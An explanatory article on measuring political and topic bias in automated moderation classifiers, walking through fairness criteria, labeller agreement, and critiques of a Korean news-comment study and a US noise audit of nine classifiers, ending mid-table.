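# Political bias by topic in automated moderation: the evidence and how to measure it

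## What moderation classifiers measure, and what bias by topic means

Automated moderation uses software to find comments and posts that may break a platform's rules, and often to act on them. It relies on a classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category such as offensive or harmless. Classifiers make mistakes, and researchers have asked whether those mistakes are spread evenly across political topics and sides. A classifier might wrongly flag more comments about abortion than about defence. Or it might treat the two topics alike but, within the abortion debate, wrongly flag one side more often than the other.

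Software now does much of the work that paid reviewers used to do. AI already handled half of content review at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Critics have long accused Meta and other platforms of political censorship. In November 2026 Meta called such claims "baseless" and said its newer AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Even if that average is accurate, it doesn't show whether the systems are politically biased, because it combines results for all topics and political sides.

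### From comment to flag

A moderation classifier turns a text, such as a comment, into numbers and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for a category such as toxicity. The operator picks a threshold, and the software flags every text that scores above it. Coral, a maker of comment software for news sites, set the default threshold at 0.8 and let each publisher change it.

Flagging a post and deciding what to do with it are separate steps. Meta (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a different system that then deletes the post, demotes it (shows it to fewer people) or sends it to human reviewers. Researchers who run comments through a classifier are therefore measuring flags, while those who track which comments disappear from a site are measuring the whole process, including human review. Reviewers can correct a lopsided set of flags or add a slant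 that the software didn't have.

The threshold deserves more attention than it usually gets, because changing it can change the difference in wrongful flags between topics even when the model stays the same. Suppose that harmless comments about abortion tend to score around 0.6, because the subject's vocabulary also appears in abuse, while harmless comments about parliament score around 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, the software wrongly flags many comments about abortion and hardly any about parliament. At 0.8, the difference almost disappears.

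A score of 0.8 does not mean that four in five readers would object. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed a decade of research with Perspective API, the best-known scoring tool, and found that its scores match neither the severity of a text nor the level of agreement among labellers. The tool's makers had scaled the scores against a test set split evenly between toxic and non-toxic texts, unlike a real comment section. Researchers chose cut-offs such as 0.7 study by study, often without reporting them.

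### The tools that researchers test

Some studies test fine-tuned models, which are language models that have learned general patterns from a large amount of text and are then trained further on comments that people have labelled. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), for instance, starts from a multilingual model and uses OLID, a set of 13,203 English posts labelled for whether they are offensive and whom they attack. Training brings the model's predictions close to the labels, so the model picks up the labellers' habits and any peculiarities in the choice of posts.

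The choice of which posts to label can introduce a topic bias before any model is trained. Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) note in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* that harmful posts make up no more than about 3% of tweets. A random sample would therefore waste most of the labellers' time, so many dataset builders instead search for abusive keywords and for political subjects known to attract abuse. A model trained on the resulting posts may learn to treat the subject itself as a sign of offence.

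Other studies use a scoring service, which scores text sent to it over the internet. The standard one has been Perspective API, launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It gives a toxicity score and separate scores for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw is shutting the service down after December 31, 2026, and will not directly help users move to another one, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

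Results from Perspective were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering its versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, and the number above the toxicity cut-off fell by 49%. Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to study those scores, but nobody will be able to score new comments with Perspective.

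The newest tools are large language models with a prompt. The operator writes out the rule in ordinary words and asks the model whether a comment breaks it. Meta began testing enforcement tools built on such models in early 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Whoever writes the prompt decides what counts as an offence and can easily change the definition. Small changes in method can change the error rates a good deal, so a result is specific to the model and prompt tested. Tech Policy Press describes an experiment on texts that mention hateful language without using it against anyone. The model wrongly flagged far fewer of them when the researchers had it reason step by step before answering.

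### Offensive, toxic and hateful

Offensive language is wording meant to insult, demean or ridicule. Hate speech is a narrower category that attacks people for a group characteristic such as religion or ethnicity. For example, "You lot couldn't run a bath" is offensive but not hateful, while "People of that faith have no business holding office" is hateful even though it contains no rude word.

Toxicity is based on a different idea, a comment's effect on the conversation. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw's labellers followed a looser rule, under which they could label a comment toxic for rudeness alone or for its likely effect alone.

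A classifier built for one of these categories measures another poorly. When Ren and colleagues tested their OLID model on an English hate-speech set, its macro-F1 fell from 0.795 to 0.431. (F1 combines the share of a category's texts that the model finds with the share of its picks that are right; macro-F1 averages this over the categories, and 1 is perfect.) They attribute the drop mainly to differences in definition. OLID's labels centre on direct profanity and insult, while the hate-speech set contains a lot of indirect discrimination in clean language.

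That probably explains only part of the fall. Macro-F1 is sensitive to the mix of harmful and harmless posts, and just 11.8% of posts in the hate-speech set count as harmless, against roughly two thirds in OLID. On OLID, the model caught 68% of the offensive posts. If it also caught 68% of the hateful posts in the hate-speech set and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones, it would score about 0.61 there, with no change in how it treats either kind of post. The different mix of posts may therefore account for roughly half of the fall.

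Korean data give clearer support for the role of definitions. *K-HATERS* (2023), which introduces a Korean hate-speech dataset, compares models trained on equal-sized samples from several datasets and tested on K-HATERS comments. One model tended to label offensive comments as hateful, while another often labeled them as normal. A third, trained on a dataset whose labels closely matched those in K-HATERS, came within 0.04 of the accuracy of a model trained on K-HATERS itself.

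The mismatch can be severe for political speech. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison of Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets from members of the US Congress. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. *Reviewing the Performance of Automated Incivility Classifiers* (Bruns, 2024) summarises a talk by the political communication researcher Patrícia Rossini, who compared classifiers with human coding of British and American tweets about immigration. The classifiers gave their highest scores to profanity and insults, but did not give high scores to discrimination or character assassination.

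Single comments show the same thing. Maiorova and Hadi P (2025) ran Detoxify, an open-source toxicity model, on comments under political TikTok videos. It gave "Shameful. What an ugly display of cruelty" a score of 0.8 and "If she were able to read she could have prepared better" a score of 0.0005. These hand-picked cases don't show how common such errors are, but they suggest an ordinary way for topic bias to arise. If people swear about one subject and sneer about another, a classifier tuned to swearing will miss more of the hostility about the second, regardless of anyone's politics.

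### Topic, target and side

In the invented comment "Senator Hale is a spineless clown for voting against background checks," the topic is gun law, the target is Senator Hale, and the side is that of people who want tighter gun laws, who in the United States are mostly Democrats.

Changing "against" to "for" reverses the side but keeps the topic, target and insult the same. Changing "Senator Hale" to "Senator Ortiz" instead changes only the target. A keyword search for "background checks" finds all these versions without distinguishing them. Guessing the side from the target is also unreliable, because people also attack politicians of their own party. In their study of posts on X during the 2024 US presidential election, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) separated side from target by asking whether toxicity reflects how partisans talk within their own circles or how they attack the opposition.

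### Unequal flags and unequal errors

People who speak of bias by topic may be making any of these claims:

- Flag rates differ by topic: the software flags a larger share of comments about guns than about defence.
- Error rates differ by topic: it is wrong more often about guns.
- Error rates differ by side within a topic: in the gun debate, it is wrong more often about one camp.

Researchers can measure flag rates with just a classifier and a set of comments sorted by topic. To measure error rates, they also need reference labels, usually human judgments of which comments are offensive. With these labels, they can calculate the base rate (the share of comments that are offensive), the false-positive rate (the share of inoffensive comments that the classifier flags) and the false-negative rate (the share of offensive comments that it misses). To support a claim about political sides, they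 need all of this and the side of each comment.

Two criteria from the study of fairness in machine learning match this division. Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, applied them to left and right; they work equally well for topics. Write F = 1 when the classifier flags a comment, T for its topic, and Y = 1 when the reference label is offensive (Y = 0 when it is not). Independence requires, for any two topics a and b,

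P(F = 1 | T = a) = P(F = 1 | T = b).

In words, the classifier flags the same share of comments in each topic. Separation requires

P(F = 1 | Y = y, T = a) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, T = b), for y = 0 and for y = 1.

This equation compares comments that are equally offensive. It holds for y = 0 when false-positive rates are equal, and for y = 1 when false-negative rates are equal. It can also be used to test sides within a topic, with T held fixed and the two sides in place of a and b.

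Suppose two topics have 1,000 comments each, and in both the classifier flags 80% of the offensive comments and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Guns | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive comments | 400 | 200 |
| Offensive and flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Inoffensive but flagged | 60 | 80 |
| All flags | 380 | 240 |
| Flag rate | 38% | 24% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |

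Separation holds exactly, but independence fails by 14 percentage points, entirely because the base rates differ. With these error rates, the flag rate is 0.8 × b + 0.1 × (1 − b), where b is the base rate, so each extra percentage point of offensive comments adds 0.7 points to the flag rate. Real topics also appear to differ in their base rates. *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (2023) found that toxicity varied widely between topics on Twitter, though it measured toxicity using a classifier's scores.

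Forcing the flag rates to match here would make the classifier miss many offensive comments. If the operator limited the gun topic to 240 flags, the classifier would miss at least 160 of the topic's 400 offensive comments, or 40%, even if every flag were correct. Jiang and colleagues argue more generally that independence may be unachievable and even undesirable when toxicity is uneven across the political spectrum.

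Equal flag rates can also hide unequal false-positive rates. If the classifier caught the same 160 offensive comments about defence but wrongly flagged 220 of the 800 harmless ones, it would flag 380 comments on each topic. Independence would hold, but the false-positive rate would be 27.5% for defence and 10% for guns.

In the table, the classifier flags 10% of harmless comments in both topics, but the share of flags that are wrong differs. On guns, 60 of the 380 flags are wrong (16%), compared with 80 of the 240 on defence (33%). Someone who reads only the flagged comments would wrongly conclude that the classifier is twice as bad on defence.

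Comparing topics can miss a bias between sides. Suppose the 600 harmless gun comments come equally from supporters and opponents of tighter laws, and 50 of the 60 false positives are comments by opponents. The false-positive rate is 16.7% for opponents and 3.3% for supporters, but the rate for the topic is still 10%, the same as for defence.

Figures for a whole platform are even less useful for detecting bias by topic. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) estimates that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. If one political subject made up 1% of all posts, Meta could wrongly remove 5% of the posts on it and add only 0.05 percentage points to that figure.

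### How far to trust the reference labels

Error rates are only as good as the labels behind them, and people disagree about what is offensive. Researchers report this disagreement with an agreement coefficient, which discounts the matches that luck alone would produce:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Cohen's kappa measures how much two labellers agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. If each labeller calls 30% of comments offensive, they will agree on 58% by chance (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing labels and graded ratings. These coefficients depend on the base rate. If each labeller called only 10% of comments offensive, the same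 80% agreement would give a kappa slightly below zero, so a low coefficient on a topic with few offensive comments doesn't necessarily mean the labelling was careless.

Even random labelling errors can look like topic bias. If labellers get one comment in ten wrong on both topics from the table, they mark 580 comments about guns as harmless, 40 of which are actually offensive. A perfect classifier flags those 40, and the analyst counts them as false positives, for a rate of 6.9%. On defence, the same rate of labelling error produces a false-positive rate of 2.7%.

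A slant that all the labellers share is harder to detect, because it raises their agreement. If every labeller treats contempt for one party as fair comment and contempt for the other as abuse, their agreement coefficient may be excellent, and a classifier that copies them will satisfy separation by side. Garg and colleagues advise dataset builders to consider labellers' political, religious and social views before labelling starts. Outsiders could never check this for Perspective, because Jigsaw did not document who its labellers were.

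## Korean news comments on six political subjects

*From Ground Trust to Truth* (Yu, Yun and colleagues, 2025) compares how often three kinds of classifier flagged comments on parliament, North Korea, defence and other political subjects. The study used 9.28 million comments from Naver, South Korea's largest news site. Apart from a check on 120 comments, it had no human labels, so it provides detailed flag rates but very little evidence about error rates.

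### The comments and their topics

Yu and colleagues built the PoliticalK.O. dataset from the roughly 114,000 political news articles that Naver carried in 2024 and the comments on them. They kept only comments of 12 to 85 characters, so long arguments are missing. In older Korean datasets, those limits would cut about the shortest tenth and the longest tenth of comments.

Each comment takes its topic from the news section of the article it was posted under. This is a practical way to sort millions of comments, but commenters don't always stick to the article's subject. To guide the language models, Yu and colleagues picked four sample comments for each topic. Three of the four for defence and foreign affairs mention the liberal Democratic Party, then in opposition, one of them apparently by a mocking nickname. Some comments counted as being about defence are therefore really about party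 politics.

The topics also differ in size. General politics, a broad category that includes many stories about individual politicians, has 60% of the comments. North Korea, the administration, and defence and foreign affairs together have about 2%. The 25,100 comments on the administration come from about 500 articles, so a few heated stories could shift the flag rate for the whole topic.

The topics also differ in when their comments were written. President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024, and that month produced 27% of the year's comments. The share was 38% for both the presidential office and defence, but 10% for North Korea. A difference between two topics may therefore partly reflect how much of each topic's data comes from the constitutional crisis.

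Finally, Naver does its own moderation. It introduced an automated filter called Cleanbot in 2019, according to Design Compass' *Naver suspends comments on political articles during election season* (2026). *K-HATERS*, which also used Naver comments, suggests that moderation had removed some of the most severe ones before the data was collected. If the same happened in 2024, and more on some topics than others, the flag rates would reflect Naver's decisions as well as the commenters' behaviour.

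### Three ways to label a comment

The first method is a vote among fine-tuned models. Yu and colleagues trained two language models on each of five Korean datasets that people had already labelled. They tried several settings and, for each dataset, kept the version with the best F1 on held-out comments. All five were versions of KcBERT, a model originally trained on Korean online comments. The method flags a comment when at least three of the five models flag it.

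The five datasets label different things. *KOLD* (Jeong, Oh and colleagues, 2022) counts any profanity, insult or threat, open or implied, as offensive, and about half of its comments qualify. *K-MHaS* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2022) labels hate speech. *Why do I feel offended?* (Park, Kim and colleagues) introduced the KODOLI dataset, which has a middle category of "likely offensive" comments, so the results of a yes-or-no classifier trained on it depend on whether that category counts as offensive. *K-HATERS* counts mild sarcasm and stereotypes as offensive. None of these four datasets contains comments from after March 2022, and neither does the fifth, UnSmile, so the models were not trained on the political vocabulary of 2024.

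The paper misprints two figures about this training data. It gives the share of offensive comments as 4.95% for KOLD and 18.06% for K-HATERS, while the papers that introduced those datasets give about 50% and 73%. The 18.06% is actually the share of K-HATERS comments with a political target. The models' test scores fit the correct shares, so the mistake probably affects only the printed table.

The second method uses prompts. Yu and colleagues chose three small language models built for Korean (Exaone, Trillion and HyperclovaX) and wrote five versions of the question:

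- the comment alone, with a request to answer yes or no;
- the comment with a definition of offensive language;
- the comment with a three-sentence summary of the article;
- the comment with four labelled samples on the same topic;
- the comment with the definition, the summary and the samples.

Each comment gets 15 answers, one from each of three models for each of five versions of the prompt. A majority of the models decides the result for each version, and a majority of the five results decides the final label. This label can differ from a simple majority of the 15 answers. For example, six yes answers are enough to flag a comment if three versions get two each, but nine are too few if two versions get three each and the other three get one each.

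The third method is a staged debate. It uses only Trillion, which had the best average F1 of the three language models on the five older datasets. For each comment, the procedure is as follows:

1. One copy of the model, with instructions to treat the comment as offensive, writes a one-sentence reason. It also receives the article summary.
2. Another copy, with the opposite instructions, writes a reason why the comment is inoffensive.
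3. Each copy receives the other's reason and writes a one-sentence reply.
4. A further copy, with instructions to act as judge, receives the comment, both reasons and both replies, and answers yes or no.

### Flag rates by topic

| Topic | Comments | Fine-tuned vote | Prompted vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential office | 1.03 million | 59.6% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| National Assembly and parties | 2.43 million | 62.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
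| North Korea | 76,400 | 58.1% | 81.9% | 80.4% |
| Administration | 25,100 | 56.6% | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| Defence and foreign affairs | 92,700 | 55.0% | 74.6% | 78.7% |
| General politics | 5.61 million | 62.2% | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| All topics | 9.28 million | 61.9% | 83.5% | 82.6% |

All three methods flag comments on defence and foreign affairs least often, and comments on general politics and the National Assembly most often. The order of the subjects in between varies more across methods. The fine-tuned vote's flag rate is 3 points higher for the presidential office than for the administration, while the prompted vote's is 2 points lower.

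The flagging rate varies more by method than by topic. The gap between the least and most flagged topics is 7.6 percentage points with the fine-tuned vote, 10.4 with the prompted vote and 5.2 with the debate. Within any single topic, the methods with the lowest and highest rates differ by 21 to 25 points.

Yu and colleagues repeated the debate on the 280,000 comments from May 2024 with each of their three language models. Exaone flagged 85.4% of the comments, Trillion 81.7%, and HyperclovaX, by far the smallest model, 50.4%. Changing the model therefore changed the flag rate by as much as 35 points, even though the comments and instructions stayed the same.

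Training data has an even larger effect. The paper doesn't give separate flag rates for the five fine-tuned models, but they can be calculated from its other scores. The model trained on KODOLI flagged about 23% of all comments, compared with about 26% for K-MHaS, 66% for UnSmile, 75% for K-HATERS and 77% for KOLD. The low rate for K-MHaS is consistent with its narrower category.

These differences also explain the fine-tuned vote's combined rate of 61.9%. Two of the five models rarely flag anything, so a comment usually needs a flag from all three of the others, which makes the combined rate lower than the rate of any of those three alone.

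General politics may be flagged more often than defence because it attracts more abuse. Yu and colleagues lean towards this explanation because the pattern recurs with all three methods. The agreement is some evidence for it, but the methods could also share a weakness. For example, if they all tend to flag comments that name politicians or parties, they will all wrongly flag more comments in the category that mentions politicians most. Flag rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

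Design Compass reported that Naver planned to start automatically closing comment sections in April 2026 on articles where Cleanbot blocks a high proportion of comments. Such a rule would close comment sections more often on heavily flagged subjects, whether or not the flags are right. Yu and colleagues didn't test Cleanbot, so their figures don't show which subjects those would be.

### How far the methods agree

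The next table gives the share of comments on which the methods produced the same label, and Krippendorff's alpha for all three together.

| Topic | Fine-tuned and prompted | Prompted and debate | Debate and fine-tuned | All three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential office | 75.9% | 83.6% | 70.8% | 65.2% | 0.41 |
| National Assembly and parties | 77.8% | 85.9% | 72.2% | 68.0% | 0.41 |
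| North Korea | 73.8% | 84.0% | 69.5% | 63.6% | 0.38 |
| Administration | 72.9% | 84.1% | 69.0% | 63.1% | 0.38 |
| Defence and foreign affairs | 76.3% | 81.4% | 68.4% | 63.1% | 0.42 |
| General politics | 75.4% | 86.3% | 72.1% | 66.9% | 0.38 |
| All topics | 76.1% | 85.8% | 71.9% | 66.9% | 0.40 |

Most of the 86% overlap between the prompted vote and the debate would be expected by chance. Both methods flag more than four in five comments, so two unrelated classifiers with the same flag rates would match on 72% of comments. Yu and colleagues take the overlap as a sign that the two methods apply similar criteria, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.858 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or about 0.50. It is only about 0.34 for the debate and the fine-tuned vote.

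Alpha is a poor guide to which topic is hardest to label. Defence and the administration tie for the lowest three-way overlap, at 63.1%, but defence has the highest alpha of any topic, at 0.42, compared with 0.38 for the administration. Flags on defence are more evenly split, so the same overlap gives a higher alpha.

Alpha was 0.28 among the five fine-tuned models and 0.64 among the five prompts. By topic, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.32 for the models and from 0.60 to 0.65 for the prompts. Yu and colleagues treat the prompts' consistency as an advantage, but all five prompts go to the same three language models, so their results may share the same mistakes.

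### Scoring the methods against their own votes

As a substitute for human labels, Yu and colleagues gave each comment the label that at least two of the three methods had chosen. Researchers call such machine-made labels pseudo-labels, and the paper calls this set "ground trust", as opposed to ground truth. Measured against these labels, the prompted vote was 95.0% accurate, the debate 90.8% and the fine-tuned vote 81.1%. The single prompt with a definition reached 92.2%, so the researchers recommended a well-designed prompt as a less expensive alternative to the more elaborate methods.

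The trouble is that each method helps to set the standard by which it is then judged. With three voters and two possible labels, a method can be "wrong" only when the other two agree against it. For any method A and the other two, B and C,

accuracy of A = 1 − (share where B and C agree) + (share where all three agree).

This is 1 − 0.719 + 0.669 = 0.950 for the prompted vote, 1 − 0.761 + 0.669 = 0.908 for the debate, and 1 − 0.858 + 0.669 = 0.811 for the fine-tuned vote. These figures match the published accuracies exactly. They show only how often each method is not outvoted, and they add no information about offensiveness beyond what is in the overlap table.

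The three methods aren't independent either. Trillion is one of the three models in the prompted vote and is used for every role in the debate. The fine-tuned vote doesn't include Trillion, so it is the most likely to be outvoted.

The paper also wrongly concludes that the fine-tuned vote tends to overestimate offensiveness. It bases this on the vote's recall (87.3%) being higher than its precision (75.4%), but these figures don't describe offensive comments alone. If they did, recall would be the share of offensive comments that the classifier finds, and precision would be the share of its flags that are right. The reasoning would then be sound, because a classifier that flags too much finds nearly all offensive comments but is often wrong.

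The published figures, however, are averages over the offensive and inoffensive categories. They are consistent with each other only if the majority vote labelled about 79.8% of all comments offensive. The fine-tuned vote flagged 61.9%. Measured against the majority vote, it missed 18.4% of all comments and wrongly flagged 0.5%. For offensive comments alone, its precision was about 99% and its recall about 77%. By the paper's own standard, this method underestimates offensiveness. The other two methods, which the paper describes as more conservative, flag more comments than the majority vote does.

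Using pseudo-labels to look for topic bias would be especially misleading. One can calculate a "false-positive rate" for each method and topic from the published scores, with the majority vote as the reference. The rate is about 14% on defence and 25% on general politics for the prompted vote, and about 36% and 27% for the debate. These rates only measure how often one method flags a comment that the other two don't, but someone who trusted the reference would report that prompting is biased against comments on general politics and that debate is biased against comments on defence.

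### The human check

Yu and colleagues compared their methods with human judgment on a small sample of 120 comments, 20 per topic. Five university graduates labelled every comment, and the majority decided each label. Their alpha was 0.62, which is moderate agreement. The paper reports only summary scores. The counts below are a reconstruction that reproduces all of those scores, in which the raters called 42 comments offensive and 78 inoffensive.

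| | Fine-tuned vote | Prompted vote | Debate | Majority of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 81 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| Offensive and flagged (of 42) | 41 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Inoffensive but flagged (of 78) | 40 | 54 | 58 | 53 |
| False-positive rate | 51% | 69% | 74% | 68% |
| Accuracy | 65.8% | 55.0% | 51.7% | 55.8% |

The methods missed almost nothing that the raters found offensive, but they flagged at least half of what the raters found harmless. The ranking also changes. The fine-tuned vote, which came last against the pseudo-labels, comes first against people. Even so, it barely improves on a program that never flags anything, which would be right about 78 of the 120 comments, or 65%. (Such a program would of course be useless for moderation, which is a reason not to rely on accuracy alone.)

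The majority vote did badly, labelling 95 of the 120 comments offensive when the raters labelled only 42. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of automated evaluation may overestimate performance and that the human sample is small. The sample is too small for fine distinctions, but the gap between 42 and 95 is much too large to be due to chance in which comments were drawn.

The raters called 35% of the sample offensive, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 27% to 44%. This share may not hold for the full 9.28 million comments, because the sample gives each topic equal weight and general politics makes up most of the dataset. If comments on general politics are offensive more often than those on other topics, the overall share will be higher than in the sample.

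The paper doesn't break down the human results by topic, and a breakdown would have almost no value with so few comments. Twenty comments on a topic would include about 13 inoffensive ones on average. If a method wrongly flagged 7 of those 13, its false-positive rate would be 54%, with a confidence interval from about 29% to 77%. With that much uncertainty, differences between topics as large as those in the flag rates would be too small to detect.

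In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025) that accompanies their paper, Yu and colleagues marked the questions about the raters' recruitment, pay and demographic background as not applicable. Readers therefore can't rule out that the raters shared a political slant.

Much larger sets of political comments exist for training. *Detection of political hate speech in Korean language* describes a classifier fine-tuned on 20,000 comments from political news. Its labels are for political hate speech, though, so they couldn't simply substitute for judgments of offensiveness.

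### Why the models flagged so much more than people

One possible explanation is the prompts' definition of offensive content. Like most definitions, it covers insults and discriminatory language, but it also covers "combative language" about parties or ideologies, sarcasm that demeans political beliefs, and misinformation that spreads "unverified or damaging political views". Under this wording, a polite but false statement about a budget could count as offensive.

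The human raters used a narrower rule, which allowed critical comments without explicit profanity if they expressed a personal opinion and didn't target a specific person or group. Some of the "false positives" in the human check might therefore arise because the raters and the software applied different criteria.

The wide definition can't explain most of the gap, however. The flag rates for the separate prompts, again worked out from the published scores, were approximately:

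| Added to the comment | Flag rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Definition | 78% |
| Labelled samples | 84% |
| Definition, summary and samples | 86% |
| Article summary | 88% |

Without the definition, the models flagged three quarters of the comments, and adding it raised the rate by only 3 points. The article summary had a much larger effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that the content of the article may have biased the models' answers. That would affect comparisons between topics, because the same comment could look worse under a story about a scandal or a military threat than under one about a routine appointment.

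In one example from the paper, a commenter asks where fairness and common sense have gone if 70% of the public supports a special investigation of Kim Keon-hee, the president's wife, and the government refuses it. The prompted vote and the debate flagged the comment, but the fine-tuned vote did not, so it counts as offensive in the majority reference. Yet it is an ordinary political complaint and contains no insult.

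The labelled samples have problems too. For each topic, Yu and colleagues took four comments posted in early 2025 and themselves labelled two as offensive and two as inoffensive. One comment labelled offensive says that people support the conservative People Power Party only because they dislike the Democratic leader Lee Jae-myung, and that all politicians should come to their senses. One labelled inoffensive asks whether the culprits in a defence corruption case should lose their property and be put to death. It's hard to find a rule that would make the first comment more offensive than the second.

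The human raters used the same samples as a guide. Two of the five prompts also include these samples, so the human labels are less independent of the methods under test. The raters still flagged far less than the language models did, so the samples didn't bring the two to a common standard.

### No labels for political side

Yu and colleagues did not label comments by political side, so their study can't show whether any of the methods makes more mistakes on conservatives' comments than on liberals', either overall or within a topic.

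The training data gives some reason to check for political bias. Among the offensive comments in KOLD that attack groups, 1,052 target progressives and 316 target conservatives. In K-MHaS, the five words most closely associated with political hate speech are all names or labels for the left. The most common is the Korean word for "catastrophe", which sounds like the given name of Moon Jae-in, the liberal president at the time. Moon's name is next, followed by the word for "left-wing" and two slurs for leftists.

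A model trained on these comments has seen many more examples of abuse aimed at the left. By 2024 the president was a conservative, and much of the anger had a different target. The model might miss new insults against Yoon while catching the older ones against Moon. It might also flag harmless comments that merely mention Moon or the left, because those words often appeared in abuse. Either error would produce an unintended political slant. This is a hypothesis that the study did not test.

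The prompts could introduce a different slant for each topic. Both offensive comments in the administration samples attack President Yoon, while both in the defence samples attack the Democratic Party or people the writer associates with it. If these samples influence the language models, the models might be quicker to flag Yoon's critics under articles about the administration and the Democrats' critics under articles about defence. The effect may be slight, with only four samples per topic, but swapping the samples between topics would be an easy way to test for it. Yu and colleagues have released the comments and the labels from each method, so other researchers could also label a sample of comments from every topic by political side.

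## American news comments on guns, abortion and general politics

The Korean study used five human raters and did not record their politics. In the United States, *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) ran nine classifiers on comments from three news channels. Democrats, Republicans and Independents then judged a sample of the comments, with separate sets on guns and abortion. The study recorded the raters' politics but not the commenters'. Its data therefore can't show whether classifiers treat one side's comments worse, but they can show how much the answer might depend on who supplies the reference labels.

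### Nine classifiers on three million comments

The comments come from the official YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Weerasooriya and colleagues started with more than 92 million comments on videos from January 2014 to August 2022 and randomly sampled one million from each channel.

Eight of the classifiers are copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, each fine-tuned on a different public dataset. The ninth is Detoxify. All nine are from around 2020, so the audit is now out of date.

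The classifiers agreed only a little. Fleiss' kappa for all nine was 0.27 on CNN comments, 0.25 on Fox and 0.22 on MSNBC.

| Classifiers that flagged the comment | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| None | nearly half |
| Exactly one | about 17.5% |
| Four or five | 10.1% |
| All nine | 0.03% |

The remaining quarter or so received two, three, six, seven or eight flags. For the 17.5% with a single flag, the outcome depends entirely on which classifier the operator installs.

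Some of this disagreement came from the study's design. The researchers reduced every dataset's labels to "offensive" or "not offensive", although one dataset covers hate speech against immigrants and women and another covers aggression. The share of offensive examples in the training data also ranged from 9% in a set of Wikipedia discussions to 83% in a set of tweets, and a model trained mostly on offensive examples will probably flag more comments. A platform choosing among tools built for its own rules might find less disagreement.

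Weerasooriya and colleagues repeated the audit on nine other collections and found that agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.18, for YouTube comments on the news outlet The Hill, to 0.29, for Gab, a social network popular with the far right. There was no clear political pattern. Kappa was higher for the left-wing channel The Young Turks (0.26) than for the conservative Newsmax (0.20), but it was also low for left-leaning MSNBC and highest for Gab. Kappa also depends on how many comments the classifiers flag, so the small differences between CNN, Fox and MSNBC are very weak evidence about politics.

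### What a noise audit can show

The noise audit comes from *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. An auditor gives the same cases to several decision-makers who ought to be interchangeable, such as judges passing sentence, and measures how much their decisions vary. The method works on millions of comments because nobody has to know the right answers.

It can even put a floor under the error rate. If exactly one classifier flags a comment, then either that classifier is wrong or the other eight are, so there is at least one error. If four or five flag it, at least four are wrong. Counting only those two groups of comments, the average error rate must be at least

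(0.175 × 1 + 0.101 × 4) / 9 ≈ 0.064.

The average classifier was therefore wrong on at least 6.4% of comments, whatever the right labels are, provided that each comment has one right label. (Whether political comments do have one right label is another matter.)

The audit can't show which classifiers made the errors, or whether the errors were concentrated on one topic or political side. It also can't detect a mistake that all nine classifiers make, such as missing contempt expressed in clean language. The channel can't be used as a substitute for a commenter's political side, since people who dislike Fox News also comment on its videos.

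### Raters from both parties

For the human study, Weerasooriya and colleagues built VOICED, a dataset of 2,310 comments: 1,110 on general politics, 600 that contain the word "gun" and 600 that contain "abortion".

They chose the general comments to include both easy and hard cases. A third had no flags or one, a third four or five, and a third eight or nine. In the full audit, roughly two thirds of comments had no flags or one. The sample is therefore much harder to judge than an ordinary comment section, and agreement on it may be lower.

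A pilot study used 117 raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Of those who signed up, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. A team that recruited there without asking about politics could easily have ended up with almost three Democrats for every Republican.

The researchers then set a quota of 20 raters for each comment, with at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents, and the last two places open to anyone. The final pool was 35% Democrats, 35% Republicans and 30% Independents. Raters judged how offensive they found each comment, guessed how offensive the other two groups would find it, and decided whether social media should allow it.

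### Agreement by topic

The next table gives Cohen's kappa between the groups' majority verdicts, and between each group and the classifiers.

| Pair | General politics | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Classifiers and Republicans | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
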